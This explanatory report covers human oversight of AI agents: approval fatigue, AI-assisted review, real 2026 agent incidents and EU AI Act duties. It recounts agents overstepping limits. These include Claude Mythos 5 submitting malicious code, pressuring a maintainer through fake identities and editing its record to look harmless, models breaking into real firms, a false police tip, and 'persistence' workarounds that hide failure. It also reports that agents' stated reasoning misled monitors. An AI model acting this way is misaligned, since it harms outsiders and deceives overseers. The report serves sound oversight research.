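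A plan can't settle choices that nobody foresaw, such as what to do when a price is missing, so someone has to step in during the work. Chen and colleagues found that people needed both the controls to intervene and the ability to recognise when a risky moment needed their judgement. Participants rated no strategy best in every respect.

People can partly make up for failing to recognize problems by stopping the agent whenever it surprises them. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents on web pages with dark patterns, which are designs that push users into choices they might not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the design when supervising an agent, because they were cautious and often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. This avoids harm but leaves the work undone. Eight participants described switching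 between the agent's written plan and the live browser, and they often missed actions because the page changed quickly.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive many requests to approve an agent's actions may stop paying close attention to them, even though asking before each action should make risky moments obvious. This is called approval fatigue. If nearly every request is for a harmless action, the requests resemble an alarm that is almost always false. In the laboratory, frequent false alarms made people slower and less accurate.

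Most of the available figures come from Claude Code, a coding agent that can run shell commands, or text instructions, on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of the agent's permission requests, while its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 percent. About 62 percent of users had at some point either switched to a mode that skips these requests or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

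A high approval rate doesn't show that people have stopped reading the requests. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. An operator who reads every request and makes no mistakes will approve 99.9 percent of them. An operator who rejects 3 percent at random will look stricter, with a 97 percent approval rate, but will have only a 3 percent chance of stopping a dangerous command.

Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposed, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely than single commands. That may be true, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with. Someone might reject one because they prefer a different method, without having noticed any risk.

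To measure detection, researchers have to know which commands are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Once per session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, much as airports project an artificial weapon into the image of a real bag. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was about.

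Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected the dangerous command. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and testers caught six that it missed. Testers rejected about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been quick to approve from the start. Without the testers' rejection rate for safe commands, the decline could also reflect more reluctance to reject any command, less ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones, or both. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most requests with its automated check, so an independent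 replication would be especially useful.

Players of a browser game did much better. They approved or blocked an AI agent's commands under time pressure, knowing that some were threats. In August 2026, scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* summarised 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs. The average player missed about a third of the threats. Players missed 12 percent of obviously destructive commands, such as deleting everything on the disk, but 35 percent of commands that went beyond the task, such as opening a file of access keys.

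The threat players missed most often was "npm run analyze", a routine-looking command that runs whatever script the project's settings list under the name "analyze". Players approved it 65 percent of the time, even though the game's log, just above the request, showed that the script would send data to an outside address. A person can't tell from the command alone whether it is safe, because that depends on what the script does.

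Players also blocked many harmless commands. They rejected a command to clear out old build files 45 percent of the time. About 35 percent of players caught every threat, but only 21 percent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

About 34 percent of the commands in the game were threats, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one threat in a whole session and had no reason to expect it. Baggage screeners miss more weapons when weapons are rare, so the difference in frequency may explain much of why the game's players missed a third of threats and Anthropic's testers missed 86 percent. The commands, the people and the time pressure also differed. Neither figure is an estimate of what share of dangerous commands developers approve at work.

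### What developers do in practice

As users of Claude Code gain experience, they approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt the agent more. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports Anthropic data showing that new users interrupt in 5 percent of turns and more experienced users in about 9 percent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and this share grows with experience. An interruption suggests that the user was paying attention at that moment, but it doesn't show that they had found an error, because people also interrupt to add instructions.

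For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at the researchers' company. The developers described four kinds of oversight. They set limits and gave standing instructions before a task, planned the task with the agent, watched it work, and reviewed its output.

People supervising agents that use computers rarely watched them. Most never chose to look at the agent's reasoning, and those who did usually skimmed it. They were more likely to suspect trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Several practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also skipped the reasoning because reading it took too much time or attention. One said that following it too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

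Dhanorkar and colleagues think developers could manage without watching the agent because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and Anthropic now promotes its newer models as practical to leave running for hours. Correcting an agent midway was also unreliable. One developer found that it "doesn't get back on track", so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Developers therefore have good reason to focus on the plan, where Chen and colleagues found the clearer benefit.

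Developers relied on four shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. They treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and judging that the code "looked legit".

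Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. Developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. But an agent can depart from its plan, and code can pass its tests and still have a defect. Developers who trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects check its work least where they are least able to recognise a mistake. The interviews can't show how many errors these habits let through, because the developers could describe only the errors they knew about.

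The same limitation affects people's judgement of how noticeable failures are. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who had experienced a failure by an agent rated it as more noticeable than did people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. The first group may not be better judges, though, because they can't take into account failures they neither noticed nor were told about.

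## Reviewers who use AI to check AI

When an AI's work is too long or technical for people to check alone, they can use another AI to research it, break it into parts or point out mistakes. Researchers call this scalable or amplified oversight. It is most useful when people and AI make different mistakes. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, for example, human testers caught six dangerous commands that the automated check missed. If they had seen the automated check's result first, they might have let those six through too.

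### Two kinds of help

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions covered facts, bias, whether an AI's message was deceptive, and whether a household robot should refuse a task. The researchers picked questions that AI models often get wrong, so the models' error rates were higher than in most everyday use.

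Three people answered each question without help, and the researchers took their most common answer. Other groups of three had one of two kinds of help. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers with a short argument for each. These appeared in random order, without the model's confidence, so that people would not simply pick the one it rated most likely. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash broke the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit, and left the rest blank. It then combined everything into a final answer for the person to review.

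Neither method worked quite as intended. On a set of deception questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, only 11 percent of the people who chose a listed answer picked the right one. On questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96 percent of the smaller answers, so people mostly reviewed its work instead of contributing their own.

In one deception question, a user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group. It answered "statistically less likely", which assumed that the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, it replied that it had no information. All three people who judged this without help correctly called it deceptive, but only one of the three who saw Sonnet's candidate answers did. One of those answers mentioned the contradiction, but another argued that the chatbot had been truthful.

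### Accuracy when the model is wrong

To see whether people still correct the model's mistakes, Shi and colleagues measured their accuracy separately for questions the model got wrong and questions it got right:

q₀ = share of questions people get right when the model is wrong

q₁ = share of questions people get right when the model is right

If the model is right on a share *a* of all questions, then

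people's overall accuracy = a × q₁ + (1 − a) × q₀

Sonnet alone was right on 65.3 percent of the questions. The table scales the results to 1,000 questions, with q₁ calculated from the published totals.

| | No help | With candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right when Sonnet was right (of 653) | 498 (q₁ = 76.3%) | 546 (q₁ = 83.6%) |
| Right when Sonnet was wrong (of 347) | 127 (q₀ = 36.7%) | 71 (q₀ = 20.6%) |
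| Right overall (of 1,000) | 625 (62.5%) | 617 (61.7%) |

Overall accuracy barely changed. With help, people got 48 more questions right where Sonnet was already right, which adds little as a check on Sonnet. But they also got 56 fewer right where Sonnet was wrong, and those are errors that people caught only when they worked alone.

Overall accuracy was even more misleading with Gemini's smaller questions. It rose from 62.5 to 64.5 percent, while q₀, now measured against Gemini's errors, fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. A company that measured only overall accuracy would have concluded that the help made its reviewers better.

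With help, people also rejected fewer of the detailed unsafe plans for the household robot, though they accepted more of the safe ones. They correctly rejected 89.7 percent of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2 percent with the candidate answers, and 84.9 percent with the smaller questions.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran the three conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The effect also varied widely by subject. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias, where people did badly without help. The candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on factual questions that called for a web search, because the assistant could not search the web.

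An earlier experiment found a similar imbalance but no harm. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which it was unsure. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues also tried dividing questions into parts, which failed on every deception question in the test. The model would turn a conversation about gardening into smaller questions about gardening, none of them about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

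### Why shared mistakes matter

A checker with higher overall accuracy can catch fewer of an AI's mistakes if it tends to get the same reports wrong. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 reports and 100 are wrong. One checker judges 95 percent of the reports correctly, but all 50 of its errors are on reports the AI got wrong, so it catches only the other 50. A second checker judges 80 percent correctly, but its errors are unrelated to the AI's, so it catches about 80 of the 100. It also objects to about 180 correct reports, and someone has to settle those disagreements.

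In Shi and colleagues' study, people without help were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of all questions. If their mistakes had been unrelated to Sonnet's, the figure would have been 21.7 percent (62.5 percent of 34.7 percent), so many of the questions Sonnet got wrong were already hard for people. When people saw the candidate answers, the share fell to about 7 percent.

Sonnet and Gemini had even more mistakes in common than people and models did. The correlation between their results was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's and models' results, where 1 would mean being right and wrong on exactly the same questions. People were slightly less accurate overall than Gemini, yet they corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions. The study included only one pair of models, so the overlap between other pairs could differ. But a company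 that adds a second model as a checker should measure how many of the first model's mistakes the checker catches, not just how accurate it is.

People and Sonnet also tended to make different kinds of mistakes. On one group of robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet did better on safe tasks, correctly accepting 15 that people refused, while people correctly accepted only one that Sonnet refused.

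### Choosing whose answer to use

If someone could always tell whether to trust Sonnet or the people, the combination would be right on 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0 percent of questions. Shi and colleagues tried many automatic rules for making this choice, a method called routing. Most rules relied on confidence. For example, the researchers asked the model each question five times and treated agreement among its answers as a sign of confidence. Compared with always using the model, a rule's benefit is

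gain = model errors corrected − correct model answers replaced

On the 3,163 questions set aside for testing, the best of these simple rules raised Sonnet's accuracy from 67.0 to about 68 percent. Perfect choices would have reached 79.1 percent. Across all combinations of question set and method, the best rules did slightly worse on average than using whichever was more accurate, the people or the model.

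The rules captured so few corrections because the model was often confident when it was wrong. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that people would have corrected, so nothing in its answers triggered the rule to consult a person. One rule for Gemini limited the replacement of correct answers so strictly that it deferred to people on only 54 questions and captured 15 of 418 possible corrections. When a language model instead read each question and decided who should answer, it captured more corrections but also replaced more correct answers.

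Xu and colleagues had the same difficulty. People were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions, but routing added only 0.4 points to the model's accuracy. On the deception questions, the model's confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance.

### Evidence without a verdict

Routing worked better in a fact-checking study where the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI that searched the web to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. It was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for the majority view of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI only 60.5 percent. Using people's answers for those 280 raised overall accuracy to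 89.3 percent. The researchers chose the cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

They then tested nine forms of AI help, each with a different group of people. Some people saw only the AI's search results and the quotations it had picked from web pages. Others also saw its reasoning, verdict, confidence or a combination of these.

On the 280 hard sentences, evidence alone raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the AI's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0 percent with the evidence and 61.5 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the evidence raised accuracy to 86 percent when the AI was right, but lowered it significantly below that of unaided people when the AI was wrong. Evidence alone was the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy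 across all 280 sentences.

This is probably because people can adopt a verdict without comparing the source with the sentence themselves, as a quotation requires them to do. The quotations were also partly independent of the AI, which had selected them but not written them. By contrast, the green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface came from the agent's own account. An AI can still select misleading quotations or miss the best source, so the evidence it gathers is not fully independent.

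In a follow-up, Jain and colleagues combined routing with evidence and reached 91.3 percent accuracy. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier experiments could take part again. When the researchers later tested people with more practice, evidence no longer helped. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were with no help.

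Even when routing raises accuracy, it can leave many errors unreviewed. The published percentages imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, of which about 111 were among the 280 sentences sent to people. Nobody checked the other 125 or so because they were in sentences the AI was more confident about.

Shi and colleagues also suggest trying cognitive forcing, in which people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Judging first did not help people catch the failing heart-sound AI, but it would at least record where people and the AI disagreed.

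### When research supports the wrong answer

People can also become more confident in a wrong answer after researching the question themselves. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the two possible answers, saw GPT-4's answer and revised their estimates. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and its accuracy was 75 percent.

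Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Their final accuracy was about 74 percent, about the same as if they had accepted every answer. Many treated a lack of contradiction as confirmation. One participant found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct.

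Like a passing test, a search that finds no contradiction is reassuring only if it could have exposed a wrong answer. Suppose research exposes 30 percent of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75 percent confident and finds nothing should now be

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 81 percent

confident. Someone who finds a contradiction should drop to zero. For the answers that are wrong, average confidence should therefore fall, to about 57 percent. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that participants gave too much weight to evidence that seemed to agree with the AI. This is what researchers mean by confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits an existing belief. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, and online sources may have been unusually misleading or hard to understand on those.

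Half of the participants also received a list of six research questions written by GPT-4, but the lists did not improve accuracy. Experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39 percent of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A model that has misunderstood a question may fail to suggest the search that would reveal the mistake.

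Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more messages with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly, and those who sent none did best. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. That strategy improves results only while people know things the model doesn't. Harder questions may also have prompted longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't show that talking to the chatbot caused the mistakes.

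### Errors in published research

In a randomised experiment, teams that used AI found fewer major errors in published research than teams that did not. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a social science study, look for errors in its code or data and propose further tests. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT however they liked, and "AI-led" teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without looking at the paper, code or data themselves.

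| Average per team | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect a study's conclusions) as teams without AI. The difference in minor errors could be due to chance. In later discussions, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but their teams had not reproduced the results any faster than teams without AI.

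Because assignment was random, this result supports more strongly than Shi and colleagues' comparison the claim that AI help itself can make people catch fewer errors. But the number of errors found varied greatly between teams. Of the errors the organisers knew about in advance, AI-assisted teams missed only about 4 percentage points more than teams without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average team missed about 85 percent of these known errors, so detection was poor with or without AI.

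The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so the AI-led results are a poor guide to what current models can do. A stronger model would probably find more errors by itself, but testing it alone couldn't show whether its help would make researchers look less closely.

### Critics that point out errors

AI critics, which look for faults in another AI's work, have helped people in some studies. The best known is CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that McAleese and colleagues trained to find bugs in code and described in 2024. According to Shi and colleagues, CriticGPT improved individuals' performance, but people working with it did not outperform the model alone.

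Criticism may be easier to use well than a verdict because it directs people to something they can check. If a critic points out that a billing program ignores refunds, the programmer can enter a refund and look at the total without having to trust the critic. A false criticism wastes only the time it takes to test, but that time adds up, and a critic that reports more problems also tends to report more that don't exist. A critic's failure to find problems is weak evidence that the work is sound, especially if the critic tends to miss the same faults as the model it is checking.

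Arguments for both sides can also help people notice a model's mistakes. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered difficult questions after talking with a language model, and half of them first read arguments for both possible answers. The longer 2025 version of *Confirmation bias* reports that these arguments improved accuracy where the model was wrong. But overall, people who read them were right 73 percent of the time, while the model alone was right 75 percent of the time. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, people who saw the AI argue for both verdicts did about as well as people with no help, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. They had twice as much text to read as people in any other version of the study, and may have ignored it.

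## Unintended actions by real agents and how they came to light

In an experiment, researchers know which of an AI's answers are wrong, so they can count how many errors people miss. When an agent does something harmful in real use, someone has to discover it before it can be counted. In 2026 several organisations reported that agents had acted against real people and companies, mostly during cybersecurity tests. No one was approving these agents' actions one by one, so approval fatigue played no part. The agents left detailed traces, but in some cases nobody examined them for months.

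### Malicious code sent to a real project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it ran seven models through 122 attempts at an exercise that required finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

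According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of the 122 runs and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, both in one run. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

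The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The team running the exercise began reading the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious change and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The team had not noticed sooner because it had no real-time monitoring designed for the exercise. The alert was partly luck, because unusual traffic triggered it, not the attack on the project. An agent that followed the same plan with ordinary-looking traffic might have gone unnoticed for longer.

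The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. Both could examine the code itself rather than rely on what the fake identities wrote about it. They also had reason to be wary, because anyone can propose a change to a public project. An operator whose own agent has usually done good work has less reason to be suspicious.

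Despite the refusal, AISI concluded that the margin had been narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that would reliably stop a more capable agent. If agents tried such a change on ten projects, and each maintainer independently had a 90 percent chance of refusing it, the chance that all ten would refuse would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

AISI is now restricting internet access during these tests and adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

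### A search prompted by another company's disclosure

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how this prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The search began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April.

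In each incident, Claude was doing a cybersecurity exercise and its instructions stated that it had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while assembling traces for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The July search had missed a set of traces from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic published a fuller analysis in September.

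| Model | What it did | What its written reasoning stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four runs | The company was real but must be part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems ran | The environment was a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | The target was simulated, then real, at which point it stopped |
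| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |

The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and their traces contained plenty of evidence. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually wrote that the system it was attacking was real. Once Anthropic started looking, it found the first three incidents in about a day, so for nearly all of the delay of up to three months, nobody was looking. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

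Anthropic initially reached two of the first three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. The public registry that hosted the malicious package automatically removed it after about an hour, which limited the damage, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own search.

Reading a trace is also less reliable if the reader accepts the agent's account of itself. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real systems because they thought the systems were simulated. By September it regretted making "such strong claims about what Claude believed" on the basis of what Claude had written. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original trace, editing the trace to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

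Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three July incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. A monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, it classified the environment as simulated and the actions as causing no real harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found a similar problem when they recreated AISI's exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. An agent's stated reasons are part of the output an operator is supposed to check, so they are not independent evidence that its actions are safe.

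### A false tip about an unsolved murder

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model indicated on a form that it might have information about one of the cases.

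The police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. Because the tip was marked as spam, it didn't waste detectives' time, but nobody had a reason to ask who had sent it.

*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police complained that the company had not informed them for months. The police said in a statement that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators". They called on technology companies to take all appropriate steps to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

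An alarm for unusual traffic, like the one at AISI, would probably not have caught the tip, because the model was supposed to be using real websites. The completed form could easily pass for a completed example task unless someone noticed what the form was for.

The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic made public in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four categories: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained restricted data, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged the cases' real-world impact to be minimal.

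Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This tends to hide a failure that would otherwise be visible, because the agent can deliver the result the user asked for instead of having to report that the task is unfinished. An operator who looks only at the result will see a success.

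OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's first search for unintended actions, and by October the company had been looking for more than two months. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published in August, describes automated monitors that the company ran over traces from recent internal tests, including tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic had also built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

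### Silent failures in one personal assistant

Most agents fail in more mundane ways than attacking someone. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 failures of a personal assistant that Wu built and uses. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as collecting news and writing an evening digest, and sends the results through messaging apps. The failures happened between 9 April and 2 June 2026, and each continued for a time while every automated indicator showed a healthy system.

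| Class of failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected behaviour of the computer or operating system | 1, plus 6 smaller events | Malformed text stopped a monitoring script for 7 days |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | A program looked for a file in the wrong places and ran without its filter for 5 days |
| Error lost or stripped of its cause | 5 | A digest failed two days running, with a message that did not explain why |
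| Fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into news of an invented crisis |
| Missed operational step or misleading diagnostic tool | 8 | Backups to an external drive failed for 60 days |

The fabrications come closest to the failures that people missed in the experiments. In one fabrication, a fault put error messages into a file that was supposed to give a language model summaries of the user's notes. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened, and the assistant delivered it as a routine digest. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible" because the system turns an internal error into fluent, believable but false output.

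The backups kept failing for so long partly because the operating system was denying both the backups and the diagnostic tools access to the drive. The tools returned empty results, which the assistant recorded as normal. Wu worked through six wrong explanations before finding the denials in the operating system's log, which was independent of the tools.

The assistant had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour, and they all passed throughout most of the incidents. A person reading the assistant's messages found roughly 70 percent of the failures. The cues were often simple, such as a digest that seemed shallow, a message that arrived in two pieces or an analysis that never came. Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the output as a user would, with no programming allowed, and reports that this still finds more than the automated checks do.

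These figures partly follow from how Wu chose the incidents. The study excluded faults that tests caught, because those never became silent failures, so the tests were bound to score close to zero and the share found by people was bound to be higher. Wu defines silence only by the automated indicators, so the study also includes some failures that any user would notice, such as one in which the assistant sent no replies for 13 hours.

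Wu's review of the first 15 incidents gives a better idea of what automated checks can do. Wu asked whether the configuration and behaviour checks in place before each incident could have caught it, and whether the checks added afterwards would stop the same kind of failure from recurring. The earlier checks would have fully caught none of the 15 and given partial warning of two, while the later ones would mostly or completely block 13. In 12 cases, the earlier checks missed the failure because nobody had thought to check that aspect of the system. Anthropic tested its new monitors on incidents it already knew about, much as Wu assessed the later checks, so those tests are weaker evidence about whether the monitors would catch an unfamiliar kind of failure.

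Checks can fail silently too. Wu found 67 checks that had run no code for months and therefore always passed. Wu discovered them after deliberately breaking something to test a new check, which still passed. Wu also added a language model to review the previous day's messages. It found real problems, including a fabrication, but it had two bugs and once wrongly flagged a message as cut short.

These findings come from one assistant on one computer over eight weeks, and its main user was also its designer. Wu acknowledges that this operator may be unusually attentive, so someone who knew less about the system might have found far fewer than 70 percent of the failures. Wu and Claude classified the incidents together without an independent check, and Claude drafted the paper. The study is good evidence that a system can pass thousands of tests and still have serious failures, but the proportions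 could be quite different elsewhere.

### Failures that nobody has noticed

An incident report can include only failures that someone noticed, so it can understate both the number of failures and how long they take to notice. If ten failures begin on the same day, and five are noticed after a week and five after a year, a report written two months after they began would list five failures with an average delay of one week. The true average is about six months. Wu's assistant had been running for only about three months when the study ended, so the study could not have included a failure that went unnoticed for longer.

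A lack of complaints from outsiders is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for 81 days without knowing that an AI had sent it, and the companies that Claude broke into had not detected the intrusions. Outsiders see only a small part of what an agent does and may be unable to tell that an agent was involved.

Organisations can search for failures instead of waiting for someone to notice them, but they tend to search for failures like the last one. After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million traces. A first scan flagged 9.2 million traces, or about 2 percent, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring about attacks over the internet, but Claude did not review the other 98 percent,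 which would include any harmful action that left no sign of internet access.

When two searches overlap, it is possible to estimate how many incidents both have missed. If the searches find n₁ and n₂ incidents, and m of these appear in both, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Anthropic's July search found three incidents, and the wider search found the same three and one more. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that no incidents remain to be found. This estimate could be too low, because the formula assumes that the searches are independent and both used AI to look for signs of internet access. If there had been ten serious incidents and only four had left clear signs, two such searches could each have found those four and missed the other six, and the estimate would still have been four. Planted faults measure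 what a search misses more directly, provided they resemble the real failures.

Reading every trace avoids some of this uncertainty when there are few traces. AISI reviewed all 122 of its runs with automated scans and expert readers, so its figure of 10 runs with unsanctioned actions is probably close to complete for that exercise. It can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006, because the tasks, the models' access to the internet and the thoroughness of the search all differed. AISI is also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

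Organisations also choose which failures to publish. Anthropic left most of the organisations' names out of its October report and gave less detail about each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in those organisations' systems. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the cases. Anthropic has agreed to let METR independently investigate the four cybersecurity incidents and to give it traces from outside the period in which the known incidents occurred.

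## Legal duties and proposals for human oversight of more capable models

The European Union's AI Act will require companies that sell or use "high-risk" AI systems to arrange for people to oversee those systems. The Act defines high-risk systems mainly by what they are for. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and Annex I covers products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. An agent that writes code or orders groceries is not high-risk just because it acts on its own, so the duties would not cover many of the agents that failed in 2026.

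### Who owes what under the AI Act

Article 14 mostly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Article 26 concerns the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* and *Article 26* give the full text.

| | Provider (Article 14) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing for oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and identify any measures the deployer should take | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
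| Noticing failures | Enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, detect anomalies and stay aware of automation bias | Monitor the system according to its instructions and keep its logs for at least six months |
| Acting on them | Enable overseers to disregard, override or stop the system | Suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if the system may be dangerous |

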